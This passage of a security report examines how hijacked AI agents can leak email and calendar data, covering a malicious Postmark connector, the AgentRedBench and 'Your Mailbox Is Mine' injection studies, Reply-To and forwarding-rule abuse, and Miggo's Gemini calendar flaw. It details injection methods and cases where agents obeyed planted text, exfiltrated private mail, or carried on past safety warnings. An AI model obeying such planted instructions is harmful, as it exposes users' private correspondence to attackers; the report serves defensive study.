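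In version 1.0.18, the connector's ordinary sending tool leaked messages in full, including any attachments. A second tool, which sent emails from templates saved in Postmark, had no Bcc line in its code, so the connector did not copy every email, contrary to Koi's account.

The table shows what Sam and Dana could have seen, depending on how the stranger's address got in.

| How the stranger's address gets in | Is it in the agent's call? | Does Dana see it? |
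|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent fills in bcc | Yes | No |
| A hijacked agent adds it to cc | Yes | Yes |
| The agent uses it in "to" instead of Dana's | Yes | No, she gets no email |
| The connector adds a blind copy | No | No |

In all four cases, the mail provider needs the address to deliver the email, which is why Koi, Snyk and Postmark all advised users to check their email logs. Logs can reveal a leak only after it has happened, but a malicious connector can't rewrite them as easily as it can leave an address out of its own confirmation.

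Postmark has since published an official npm package, @activecampaign/postmark-mcp. Postmark says its tools now carry MCP's risk hints, though a fake connector could copy those along with the rest of the code.

### How often planted text redirects a message

A hijacked agent could also fill in a bcc argument itself. No publicly disclosed real-world attack seems to have used planted text to make an agent do this, and the best evidence on changed recipients comes from simulations.

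Dingeto and Leeney, researchers at the company StackOne, published *AgentRedBench* in June 2026. It tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 215 scenarios covering 24 workplace services, including Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar and Salesforce.

In each scenario, a user makes an ordinary request and the agent uses simulated versions of the services. The attacker controls only content that an outsider might plausibly have placed there, such as the body of an email or a note in a customer record. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, acts as the attacker. It writes this text, gets feedback on the result and can try up to five times. The same model also serves as the judge of whether the attack worked.

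The attacks rely on details missing from the user's request. In one example, the user asks the agent to reply to any urgent message in the inbox but doesn't say where to send the reply. The attacker plants an email that asks for confirmation at a different address, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends the reply the user requested to that address instead of the sender's.

Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-nano had the second-lowest rate, at 63.7%. These figures include partial successes. Across the 12 Gmail scenarios, the rate ranged from 25% for GPT-5.4 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but those scenarios mix several kinds of attack.

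GPT-5.4, used as a second judge, reviewed 178 attempts from a related run and agreed with Haiku 92.1% of the time on whether any harm had occurred. In most of the disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had not, so Haiku doesn't seem to have inflated the rates.

A smaller experiment, with Haiku as the target, provides separate results for attacks that replaced the destination. A destination could be an email recipient, a chat channel or the person assigned to a task. The table compares these attacks with two other kinds.

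| Attacker's attempts | Replaced destination (22 scenarios) | Altered content (34 scenarios) | Attacker's link in the agent's answer (40 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.7% | 47.1% | 80.0% |
| The same text up to three times | 36.4% | 73.5% | 82.5% |
| Up to three attempts, rewritten after feedback | 45.5% | 82.4% | 90.0% |

Replacing the destination was the hardest of the three, but it still worked in 10 of the 22 scenarios when the attacker could adapt. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 27% to 68%. Rewriting the text succeeded in only two more scenarios than repeating it.

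The attack also works across services. In another 50 scenarios, text planted in one service, such as a note in a customer database, was meant to cause a harmful action in another, such as email. Haiku carried out 34 of these actions.

### Why the rates are upper bounds

Dingeto and Leeney began with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only the 648 in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded during development. They then limited the number of scenarios for each combination of service and attack type, and the final run completed 215 before it reached a time limit.

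Every scenario in the set therefore contains an attack that had already worked on some model. The success rate would be lower in a random sample of plausible requests, because in many of them the planted text would achieve nothing. For this reason, the researchers call their absolute rates upper bounds and put more weight on how the models rank.

We can't correct for the selection by dividing 648 by 1,731, because some of the discarded candidates failed for reasons unrelated to a model's resistance, such as referring to tools that didn't exist.

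The selection also complicates the comparison between models. Because the researchers kept scenarios based on Haiku's failures, the set is likely to be especially hard for Haiku. Haiku's rate of 79.5% is 47 points above Sonnet's, and the selection may explain some of that gap. It is harder to explain the gap between Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models this way, since the researchers didn't choose scenarios based on those models' failures.

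### What an explicit limit does

Two other types of attack almost never worked. In one, the attacker plants text telling the agent to set extra arguments during an update the user requested, such as lowering a task's priority while rewriting its description. This succeeded 0–2% of the time across the eight models. In the other, the attacker plants text telling the agent to take an additional action, such as posting a comment after reading a task. This never succeeded.

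In both types, the user had ruled out the change in advance by telling the model to update only the description or not to post comments. The planted text directly contradicted these instructions, and the models followed the user. The attacks on destinations, by contrast, could exploit something the user had left unspecified.

The first type resembles Sam's problem quite closely, because an added blind copy is also an extra argument in an otherwise correct call. Writing "send this to Dana and nobody else" may well help Sam prevent the blind copy, but the examples concern fields such as priority and status, not email recipients.

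The evidence for these low rates is also weaker than for the others. By the paper's counts, the other three attack types make up all 215 scenarios, so the 0–2% must come from separate runs, whose size the paper doesn't give. The paper also doesn't compare the same attacks with and without the limit, which would show how much of the resistance came from the user's wording.

An explicit limit such as "only to Dana" also doesn't protect against planted data, because an agent that has been given the attacker's address as Dana's can obey the limit and still write to the attacker. Such a limit would not have affected postmark-mcp either.

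### Filtering the text before the agent reads it

Dingeto and Leeney also trained a filter, AgentRedGuard, that inspects what each service returns and blocks suspicious text before the agent sees it. They tested it with three models on scenarios where attacks had previously worked, and it reduced the attack success rate from 86–88% to 10–11%.

The AgentRedGuard filter caught 75 of 76 attempts to replace a destination on four services excluded from its training. It raised no false alarms on 110 harmless responses. Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the 133 attacks of all types in the same comparison. It had also missed all the planted data in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

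AgentRedGuard had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on attacks from the same benchmark and the other filters were not. The researchers say the attacks share recurring features, such as official-sounding notes about record-keeping, that a small classifier can learn. A version trained without any replaced-destination attacks caught 81.7% of those attacks. A real attacker could avoid the familiar phrasing, so performance outside the benchmark may be even lower.

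### Whether tests cover Cc and Bcc

AgentRedBench reports no separate results for Cc or Bcc. Its published examples of replaced destinations check the "to" argument, and none describes an agent that keeps the right recipient and adds another. The researchers withhold the full set of scenarios to keep it out of training data, so it could contain a few such cases.

A replaced recipient is easier to notice than an added one. If the agent sends a report to a stranger instead of Dana, she may ask for it, but if the agent sends it to Dana and blind-copies the stranger, she gets what she expected. An evaluation that checks only whether the "to" address belongs to the attacker could count the run with the blind copy as safe.

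AgentDojo (2024) pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals. Its first release had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. After each run, fixed code rather than a model checks the state of the environment to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo's tool for sending email accepts cc and bcc lists, so an agent in the simulation could add a blind copy. But its headline results don't include a separate success rate for attacks that do this. We therefore can't infer from a low overall attack success rate how often an agent would keep Dana in the "to" field and add a stranger to bcc.

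Kodathala and colleagues tested an added blind copy directly, with 15 models as approvers, but they measured whether a reviewer catches the change, not how often planted text causes it. Measuring how often would require scenarios in which the user names the recipient, the agent keeps that recipient, and the attacker tries to add one more address, first to cc and then to bcc.

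## Reply addresses and forwarding rules

A changed reply address or a new forwarding rule exposes emails that nobody has written yet, while a blind copy exposes only an existing one. A single approval from Sam gives the attacker Dana's reply or, in the case of a forwarding rule, every email people send Sam from then on.

### Where a reply goes

Resnick's standard for email headers makes Reply-To optional. When present, the header lists the address or addresses where the email's author suggests sending replies. Without it, replies should go to the From address by default. The current version of the standard dates from 2008, but the rules are older. According to the IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)*, a new version was awaiting publication in May 2026.

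When someone answers an email, the mail program usually fills in the Reply-To address, though the person can choose a different one. D. J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who also writes mail software, cites a 1997 survey in which most mail programs sent replies to the Reply-To address and used the From address only when there was no Reply-To. The header has ordinary uses, such as Bernstein's example of an author whose From address can send mail but not receive it. A mail service therefore has no obvious reason to reject a message because its From and Reply-To addresses differ.

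Software can set the Reply-To header through Gmail's API, which accepts a complete message with its headers, or through Microsoft Graph, the API for Outlook mail, which has a replyTo property. But an agent can set the header only if its connector has an argument for it, and the sending tool in postmark-mcp had none.

### An outgoing email with the attacker's reply address

In Sam's pending call, replyTo was sam.okafor@example.net. Dana receives the report from Sam's real account, so the sender looks normal. Veit, Mossano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* that mail programs take the displayed sender from the From header. Dana sees example.com, but when she presses Reply, her mail program puts the example.net address in the To line.

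She could notice the wrong domain there, but the part before the @ is Sam's name, and she has little reason to check an address that her mail program filled in. Halpin (2020), in *SoK*, a review of the PGP standard for encrypting email, warns that users may not realise a reply can go somewhere other than the From address. Halpin was concerned with attackers who alter the header in transit. An attacker who has hijacked Sam's agent can have it write the header before the email is sent, so they don't need to intercept anything.

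The usual checks against forged senders don't help either. As Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023) explain in *Forward Pass*, a study of email forwarding, the DMARC standard checks whether the domain in the From header matches one that other tests have verified. Sam's email passes because it does come from example.com and DMARC doesn't check the reply address.

The attacker receives Dana's reply, along with any earlier text that her mail program quotes. Sam receives nothing and may assume that Dana hasn't replied yet. The attacker can then answer Dana's questions as Sam, and her further replies also go to the attacker. This suits payment fraud, which often requires the fraudster to keep a conversation going. For example, a message about new bank details can come from a real account while any questions about it go to the attacker.

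Sam might eventually discover the attack if Dana's replies never arrive. But Reply-To accepts multiple addresses, so an attacker could list Sam's real address alongside the false one. Sam would then get Dana's reply as usual, and the attacker would get a copy. Dana would be more likely to notice this version, though, because the To line of the reply would show two addresses instead of one.

"Reply all" doesn't reliably include Sam, because it adds the people to whom the original email was addressed, and Sam was its author. Resnick's standard also makes including those people optional for mail programs when the original has a Reply-To header.

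### An incoming email with the attacker's reply address

The Reply-To header on an incoming email can also misdirect the agent's reply. Suppose Sam receives an email that appears to come from Dana and asks for the third-quarter report. The From line has her correct address, but the Reply-To line has a stranger's. Sam tells the agent to answer her and attach the report. An agent that follows the email standard addresses the reply to the stranger.

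In this attack, an ordinary header supplies the false address. The attack needs no persuasive text, unlike the AgentRedBench attack with the urgent message, so it is closer to planted data.

Sam's chance of catching it depends on the reply tool. If the tool has a "to" argument, the stranger's address appears in the call. But a reply tool may need only the original message's identifier and the new text, and the mail service then works out the recipient. In that case, even a complete list of arguments would show Sam only a string of random characters and a polite cover note, with no address.

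The attacker does have to get a forged From line past the mail provider. They could instead use their own account under Dana's name and get the replies without Reply-To, but then the sender's address would be wrong too. Forgery is harder than it used to be, but Liu and colleagues found ways around the checks by sending forged emails through forwarding services. In one test, an email with a forged state.gov address reached a Gmail inbox without a warning. The researchers used their own accounts and reported the problems to the providers, which may have fixed them since 2023.

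A warning whenever From and Reply-To differ would catch both of Sam's cases, but it would also flag many emails from newsletters and support desks. The difference is more suspicious when From shows a known colleague and Reply-To has an unfamiliar domain.

### Setting up forwarding in Gmail

A forwarding rule doesn't depend on anyone pressing Reply. Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account* describes how a user creates one:

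1. The user opens Gmail's settings and enters a forwarding address.
2. Gmail sends a verification link to that address.
3. Whoever owns the address clicks the link.
4. The user returns to the settings, reloads the page, turns on forwarding, chooses what happens to Gmail's own copy of each email, and saves.

When automatic forwarding is on, Gmail forwards every new message except spam. To forward only some messages, such as those from a particular sender, the user creates a filter and picks a verified address from a list.

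The verification step protects the owner of the destination address from unrequested mail. It does little to protect Sam, because an attacker who owns that address will receive the verification link and can click it.

Having to confirm a forwarding address makes the attack more awkward. A hijacked agent working in Sam's browser would have to enter the address, wait for the attacker to click the confirmation link, and then return to turn on forwarding. If each of the agent's steps needed approval, Sam would have two chances to refuse. If he had given Claude's Chrome extension the broader permission for the whole website, he might have no chance to refuse.

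Forwarding is harder for an agent to set up through a Gmail connector. According to Google's *Method*, a reference page for Gmail's programming interface, only a service account with authority over an organisation's whole domain can add a forwarding address through that interface, so a connector with access only to Sam's mailbox can't. Claude's Gmail connector has a create_filter tool, but even if that tool can set a forwarding action, the destination must already be an approved forwarding address.

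According to a 2024 copy of Google's developer guide, forwarding works only if someone has verified the address or it is in the user's own domain, its subdomains or its registered aliases. These conditions stop a connector from sending Sam's mail straight to a new outside address, but it could still forward the mail to another account at example.com. That matters if the attacker is a colleague or controls a colleague's mailbox.

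Gmail also displays a notice in the inbox, with the destination address, for the first week after someone turns on forwarding or creates a forwarding filter. Google advises anyone who sees an unexpected notice to change their password immediately and turn off forwarding. Turning off forwarding is the essential step after a hijacking, since the attacker may never have had Sam's password. Sam could miss the notice if he is on holiday that week, or assume he set up the forwarding himself, and Gmail's help page describes no later reminder.

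### Setting up forwarding in Microsoft 365

In Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, a user or a program can create an inbox rule, which applies chosen actions to messages that meet set conditions. A program can do this with a single request through Microsoft Graph, but it needs the MailboxSettings.ReadWrite permission, and Microsoft lists no alternative. An organisation can therefore let an agent read and send mail without letting it create rules.

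According to Microsoft's *messageRuleActions resource type*, a rule can forward a message, forward it as an attachment, mark it as read or move it to Deleted Items. A rule could combine these actions to forward a message to the attacker and move Sam's copy to a folder he seldom opens.

A rule's name may not show what the rule does. In a sample from Microsoft's *New-MgUserMailFolderMessageRule*, a rule called "From partner" takes mail from senders whose address contains "adele" and forwards it to Alex Wilbur. The sample is harmless, but an approval screen that displayed only the rule's name would omit the forwarding address, which is the one value Sam needs to check.

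Liu and colleagues tested 16 email providers and found that ten, including Outlook, iCloud and Fastmail, let a user forward mail to any address without confirmation from that address's owner. Two of the ten notified the destination address. They studied forwarding as a way to deliver forged emails, not to steal mail, but the same gap would let an attacker skip the second and third steps that Gmail requires.

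Microsoft 365 has a different protection, an outbound spam policy that controls automatic forwarding to external recipients. The default setting is "Automatic - System-controlled", which Microsoft says originally allowed external forwarding and now blocks it. The rule can still exist in Sam's mailbox, but the forwarded messages bounce with a notice that the organisation doesn't allow external forwarding.

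An administrator can turn external forwarding back on, and several settings control it. Microsoft's Exchange team explains that administrators can also set forwarding on the mailbox itself, where a search through the user's inbox rules wouldn't find it. In *Microsoft Exchange Online*, last modified in August 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA tells administrators to clear the "Allow automatic forwarding" box for the default remote domain and then for every other domain on the list. An exception for one business partner could let mail out through that partner's domain.

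The default block leaves three gaps. It only stops forwarding to external recipients, so a rule can still forward email to another mailbox in the same organisation. It is a control for organisations, so it may not cover personal Outlook accounts, where Microsoft Graph can also create rules. And it only applies to automatic forwarding, so it doesn't stop the agent itself from emailing a stranger.

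### Why one approval can expose all later mail

When Sam approves a forwarding rule, the mail provider stores it and applies it to every matching message that arrives afterwards, whereas the agent sends an approved email only once. The agent makes no further tool calls for the rule, so Sam sees no more approval screens. The rule would keep running even if he disconnected the agent the same afternoon.

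Dana and the other people who write to Sam can't see the forwarding either. In most of the methods that Liu and colleagues describe, the provider passes the message on with the original sender still in the From line and sends nothing back to that sender.

Many websites send password-reset links and sign-in codes by email, so an attacker who receives all of Sam's forwarded mail may also be able to get into his other accounts. With a filter, the attacker could collect only those messages.

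MITRE's *Email Collection* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that a forwarding rule can preserve an attacker's access to a victim's mail after an administrator has reset the password. It reports that Star Blizzard used forwarding rules for this purpose, and that Scattered Spider used them to redirect emails warning users of suspicious activity on their accounts. LAPSUS$ created an organisation-wide rule that sent all incoming and outgoing mail to an account the group had set up.

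MITRE's entry describes attacks by people with access to an account, and none that used an AI agent. The attacks still show how useful a forwarding rule is to an attacker once it exists. MITRE recommends regular audits of forwarding rules and says organisations should consider disabling external forwarding. An ordinary audit can miss some rules, because an attacker can use a lower-level Microsoft interface to hide a rule from Outlook and most administration tools. An agent's rule-making tool probably wouldn't let it hide a rule this way.

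A mailbox rule can cause harm without forwarding mail outside the organization. Red Canary, a security company, describes payroll and wire fraud in which an attacker uses a victim's account to request a change to payment details. Mailbox rules then delete or move the sent messages and put the replies in the Junk folder, so the account's owner doesn't notice the exchange. Blocking external forwarding would not affect those rules.

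An agent might also forward mail without creating a forwarding rule. If a ChatGPT task triggered by new Gmail messages had permission to send mail without asking, an attacker who changed its instructions could make it send each message to a stranger. The mail provider would treat these as ordinary outgoing emails, so neither Gmail's verification nor Microsoft's default block would apply. This is inferred from the features, not from a reported attack.

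### What researchers made real email agents do

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of deployed email agents and now includes results for models released in 2026. The attacker knows only the victim's email address and sends a message to it. An agent reads the message when the victim later asks it to deal with the mailbox.

Most earlier attacks tell the agent to drop the user's task and do something else. This attack gives the agent a false account of the mailbox's technical state and presents the attacker's action as the repair needed for the user's task. In all 353 successful attacks in the controlled experiment, two reviewers found that the model's recorded reasoning treated the false account as true and that the model acted on it.

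The researchers defined five operations that an attacker might want from the agent: showing the content of an email, searching the mailbox, creating a draft, sending it, and deleting an email. They combined these into four goals. They tested each goal with five attack emails on every combination of six models and four software frameworks, for a total of 480 trials. They judged success by the result, such as whether a private email arrived in the attacker's inbox.

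| Attacker's goal | Operations used | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Get private emails | Search, draft, send | 92 of 120 (77%) |
| Send phishing emails to the user's contacts | Search, draft, send | 81 of 120 (68%) |
| Give the user a false answer | Show content | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Fill the mailbox with drafts or delete messages | Draft, delete | 85 of 120 (71%) |

Overall, 73.5% of the attacks worked. They succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.5%) and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85%). In the same setup, four standard attacks that only planted an instruction succeeded 5–8% of the time. As in NIST's hijacking tests, testing with standard attacks greatly understated the risk.

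The team then attacked 63 working email applications from GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This time the researchers always tried to obtain a private email, repeating the attack until it worked. They succeeded on every application, with every model and on all ten email services tested, after an average of fewer than two attempts.

The 100% success rate is higher than the controlled result, but it measures something different. On Gmail, it took 696 attempts to get 378 successes, so about 54% of attempts worked. The figure across email services is 53%. The paper's total of 870 tests also seems to count 63 of them twice, because GPT-5.2 with Gmail appears in both parts of the experiment with the same number of attempts. The lower success rate per attempt gives users little protection, since an attacker can easily send a second email.

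The study provides less evidence about approval screens. Of the 63 applications, 57 carried out mailbox operations without asking the user to confirm each one. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations. The researchers say this reduces the practical impact, but an agent can still give its user a false answer without approval. In the controlled trials, only 12 of the 127 failures came from a request for confirmation or further authorisation. The applications came from public code collections, so the results don't describe the email features of ChatGPT or Claude.

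Defences that examined text did poorly. General-purpose prompts and detection filters left the attack success rate at roughly 70–73%. AlignmentCheck had let most of the planted data through in the tests by Choi and colleagues, but here it lowered the rate to 37.5%. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for a given task, lowered it to 26.7%.

The researchers' own defence, EmailStateGuard, stopped all 480 attacks. It queries the mail provider to verify the claimed condition, then checks whether the tool, recipient and scope of the action fit the user's task. A forwarding address that Sam had never mentioned should fail the second check, though the researchers didn't test that. They built the guard for this particular attack, and an attacker who knew how it worked might do better.

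Wu and colleagues reported the problems to 67 vendors, of which 22 acknowledged them. The vulnerabilities remained unfixed when the paper appeared.

All of these attacks were demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts with invented emails. None of them set a Reply-To header or created a forwarding rule, and neither did the real attack through postmark-mcp. An agent that can be led to search a mailbox and send its contents to a stranger could still plausibly be led to fill in a reply address, if its connector accepted one. It is harder to infer that an agent could be led to create a forwarding rule, because it would also need a tool for mailbox settings and would have to get past the provider's restrictions.

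### How much mail each change exposes

The table assumes that the change succeeds and that the provider doesn't block it.

| Change | Mail the attacker receives | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind copy on one email | That email and its attachments | Nothing further to stop |
| Reply-To on an outgoing email | The answers, often with earlier text, and possibly the rest of the thread | Someone notices the address |
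| Reply-To on an incoming email | The user's reply, and any later replies in the thread | The user refuses a reply or notices the address |
| Forwarding filter | All later mail that matches | Someone removes the filter |
| Forwarding of all mail | All later mail, except spam in Gmail | Someone turns it off |
| Connector that adds blind copies | Every email sent with the affected tool | Someone removes the connector |

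If Sam receives 40 emails a day, a rule that forwards everything exposes 280 in the week when Gmail displays its notice and 1,200 in a month, while a blind copy exposes one. The incoming Reply-To is the only reply-address or rule change in the table that may require a new approval for each email the attacker receives, because Sam's agent has to write every answer.

The number of diverted emails is only a rough guide to the damage. A filter that forwards only messages from Sam's bank might send out three emails a month, and one misdirected reply about an invoice could do more harm than a year of forwarded newsletters. Sam also has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong when the rule is narrow, particularly if it moves his own copies out of the inbox.

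## Calendar guests and event visibility

Sam might also ask the agent to schedule a meeting with Dana about the third-quarter figures. Several people can read a calendar event, and the calendar service keeps their copies up to date. An agent can therefore disclose information without composing an email, either by adding a guest or by writing private text into an event that other people can already see.

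### What an event contains

A narrated view might read "Schedule the Q3 review with Dana for Thursday at 10." That covers a title, a time and one guest. The event record in Google's developer documentation has many more fields, including a guest list and a visibility setting. An organiser can let guests invite others, modify the event and see the other guests, according to WSO2, a company that makes software for connecting services. An event can also have up to 25 attachments, which must be Google Drive files according to Google's *Calendar API . events*.

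| Field | What it controls | What a wrong value could do to Sam's meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Guests | Who receives the event | A stranger gets the details and later changes |
| Description | Free text, such as an agenda | Guests read notes that Sam meant to keep to himself |
| Visibility | Whether people with access to the calendar see the details or only a busy slot | Colleagues read about a confidential meeting |
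| Permission to see other guests | Whether guests can read the guest list | Dana can't see that a stranger is on it |
| Permission to modify | Whether guests can edit the event | A stranger changes the meeting link after Sam's approval |
| Permission to invite others | Whether guests can add guests | A stranger brings in more strangers |
| Attachments | Links to files | A stranger gets the link, though the file's own permissions determine whether it opens |
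| Notices | Which guests get an email about the change | Dana gets no email that might alert her |
| Choice of calendar | Where the event is stored | The event appears on a calendar the whole team reads |

An added guest is usually easier to notice than a blind-copied recipient, because Dana can read the guest list. If the agent also turned off her permission to see other guests, the stranger would be hidden from her. Sam could still find the extra guest by opening the event in his own calendar.

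Guests' permission to modify an event is off by default, according to the software company Transposit's copy of Google's definitions. To edit Sam's meeting later, an attacker would therefore need the agent to change that setting as well as the guest list.

The choice to send notices is part of the request to Google rather than the event, so Sam couldn't check it by opening the event afterwards. HexDocs' *GoogleApi.Calendar.V3.Api.Events*, which documents a software library for Google Calendar, warns that some emails may still go out even when a program deletes an event with the older notification setting turned off.

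Adding a guest to a recurring meeting is like setting up an email forwarding rule. If Sam approves a weekly meeting with a stranger on the guest list and later writes an agenda into each event, the stranger can read every agenda.

Claude can manage guest lists, so a hijacked Claude could in principle add a guest. No publicly disclosed attack seems to have made an agent do this or change an event's guest permissions, visibility setting, attachments or notices. The best-documented leak through a calendar event used the event's description.

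### Private text in an event that others can read

Suppose Sam's company lets colleagues open each other's calendars. A colleague can read the details of the Q3 review, but a meeting about redundancies that Sam has marked private appears only as a busy slot. A hijacked agent could copy the private meeting's details into the description of a new event with ordinary visibility. The colleague could then read them there, even though the original event would still be private.

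This attack creates a new event without adding guests or changing existing events. If Sam saw the complete tool call, he could catch the copied text by reading the description. But the call wouldn't show him who could read the event, because that depends on his calendar's sharing settings, which aren't among the call's arguments.

### The Gemini flaw that Miggo disclosed

Miggo, an application security company, demonstrated this kind of leak with Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The flaw became public on 19 January 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Miggo's report at length. The attack ran as follows:

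1. The attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in the description. At this point nothing else happened.
2. The target later asked Gemini an ordinary question about the schedule, such as whether Saturday was free.
3. To answer, Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the attacker's, and followed the planted instructions.
4. Gemini summarised the target's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event.
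5. Gemini told the target that the time slot was free.

The attacker couldn't choose when this would happen. According to CyberInsider, Gemini read all the entries for the date it was asked about, so the planted event could sit unused until somebody asked about that day. The new event was titled "free", which matched Gemini's answer and would probably not have worried someone who glanced at the calendar.

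Google already had a separate model checking for malicious prompts, but it didn't stop the attack. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, explained that the planted text looked like a plausible user request. It became harmful only because it came from someone else and Gemini had access to the target's private meetings.

### Whether the attacker was a guest

Press accounts differ on how the attacker was able to read the summary. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* reported that Gemini would create the event and "add the attacker", which suggests the attacker became a guest.

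Miggo's wording suggests that the attacker read the new event through existing access to the calendar, not as a guest. Eliyahu wrote that "in many enterprise calendar configurations, the new event was visible to the attacker". That qualification would be unnecessary if the attacker were a guest, because a guest could read the event under any configuration. TechRadar quotes the same sentence further down in its article. CyberInsider also says the leak depended on the organisation's sharing settings, and Information Security Buzz describes the new events as visible to other users in many companies. None of the instructions Miggo describes told Gemini to add a guest.

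Gemini probably couldn't have added a guest anyway. A March 2026 copy of Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* lists adding or inviting people among the things Gemini can't do. Gemini also can't edit an existing event's description, but it can write one for a new event, which is all the attack needed. That copy is about two months newer than Miggo's disclosure, but Google (2024) had already announced the same limit on guests for Gemini in Gmail, and Google (2025) repeated it the following April.

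The difference affects who could have carried out the attack. If Gemini had added the attacker as a guest, anyone with an email address could have received the summary. An attacker who isn't added as a guest must already be able to read the target's calendar. This attacker is most likely a colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's account, but could be an outside partner the company shares calendars with.

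### Whether Gemini asked first, and what Google changed

Gemini created the event without asking for confirmation, so the target had no chance to refuse it. According to CyberInsider, the target didn't have to click on anything, approve any permissions or open the malicious invitation. Willing (2026), in *A Google Calendar Invite, a Hidden Prompt*, quotes Miggo as saying that the attack worked "without any direct user interaction", and Miggo makes the same point in *Don’t Accept This Invite!*, its announcement of a live demonstration. The target did, however, have to ask Gemini about the schedule.

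The case therefore shows what an agent can do without approval, not how a person overlooks a field. An approval screen might have helped, depending on what it showed. If it showed only the title and time, the user would have seen an event called "free", which looks harmless after a question about free time. Only the description would have revealed the private meetings.

SecurityWeek reports that Google confirmed and addressed the vulnerability. The published accounts don't describe the fix, so it isn't clear whether Google added a confirmation step, blocked the planted text or restricted what Gemini could write into an event. They also don't mention any victims outside Miggo's tests.

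According to Google's March 2026 help page, users can reverse a calendar action by selecting Undo in a notification. This suggests Gemini was still creating at least some events without asking first. Undo is useful for a mistaken appointment, but it doesn't help much with a leak because a colleague may already have read the event description. Google also notes that Undo can't recall an email sent to guests about a changed event, and that Gemini can't undo an event it created while its voice mode, Gemini Live, was running in the background.

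### Earlier attacks through invitations

The year before, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) described 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. The researchers tested the attacks on their own accounts. In the calendar attacks, they put the instructions in the invitation's title rather than the description, which Miggo later used. The attacks started when the user asked about upcoming events.

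Most of these demonstrations used the invitation only to get instructions to Gemini and did not change the calendar.

| What the planted invitation caused | Effect on calendar data |
|---|---|
| Gemini deleted an event | Changed: a random upcoming event disappeared |
| Gemini added an event | Changed: a new event appeared |
| Gemini sent meeting titles to an outside website | Disclosed but not changed |
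| Gemini gave abusive replies or promoted an investment | None |
| Gemini opened windows, started a boiler or turned on lights | None |
| Gemini opened a website that located the user or started a download | None |
| Gemini opened Zoom and streamed video of the user | None |

In the paper's text, the abusive and promotional replies come from invitations, but its summary table lists a Google document as their source. The other scenarios include the theft of email subjects, which started with an email, and a worm that the researchers proposed as an extension of that attack.

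Nassi and colleagues sent two invitations to steal the meeting titles. The first led Gemini to put the titles into a web address, and the second led it to open that address in the phone's browser. The website's log then contained the titles of six meetings. The attack required no guest and no shared calendar, so an outsider could have used it if the invitations reached the target's calendar.

In several of the attacks, the attackers also instructed Gemini to wait for an ordinary reply, such as a thank-you, before acting. Gemini's calendar component couldn't start other components, such as the one that controls lights and windows, but it passed its output, including the planted title, to a central model that could.

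*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of attacks on language models, classifies the invitation as "initial access", the attacker's way in. The planted event can affect Gemini again whenever the user asks about the calendar, though the attack doesn't work every time.

Nassi and colleagues rated the privacy impact of adding or deleting an event as negligible because they were considering missed appointments and fake meetings. Miggo's attack suggests this rating was too low for added events, because a new event can contain text copied from private ones.

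### What the 2025 fixes covered

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that detect planted instructions. It said it had validated these defences through extensive internal testing.

Miggo's attack, made public seven months later, still created an event without the user's confirmation. Google may not have treated creating an event as a sensitive action, which would be understandable for routine events such as a dentist's appointment. Or the confirmation step may have failed to appear when it should have.

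The researchers had proposed a stricter rule. If one request leads the same component to use several tools, the assistant should ask the user before every tool after the first. The rule appears to cover Miggo's attack, in which Gemini read the calendar and then created an event. It would also interrupt legitimate requests, such as asking Gemini to find a free hour and book it.

The researchers estimated that combining such measures would reduce the risk of stolen meeting information from "very high" to "medium". They reached this estimate by rescoring the attack's difficulty and did not test the defences, so it depends on their assumptions about the attacker.

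### Later cases and the supply of malicious invitations

Browser agents, which operate websites for the user, can also read invitations. On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026) disclosed a group of vulnerabilities in these agents, including Perplexity's Comet. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that began when a user asked Comet to accept a meeting. Instructions in the event led Comet to read files on the user's computer and send them to the attacker in under a minute. Comet produced internal safety warnings during the attack but carried on.

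Zenity describes no change to the guest list, description or any other calendar field, so the invitation was again only an entry point. Zenity says the flaw that allowed the file theft was fixed before publication. The Decoder reports that a second attack could take over a user's account with the password manager 1Password. It also reports that some of the two companies' fixes were optional, which left the default configuration exposed.

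Malicious invitations have also become much more common in ordinary phishing. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point, which counted a few thousand emails with such invitations in April 2026, more than 118,000 in September, and over 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. These invitations try to trick people into entering passwords or installing software, and the figures don't show how many, if any, contain instructions for an AI agent.

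They do show that attackers can get events onto calendars in large numbers. Zorz also quotes Mark Morris of the security company Sublime, who warns that an event may reach the calendar even if a filter quarantines the email that delivered it. If the event contained planted instructions, an agent could still read them there. Zorz advises security teams to make sure removing a malicious email also removes its event.

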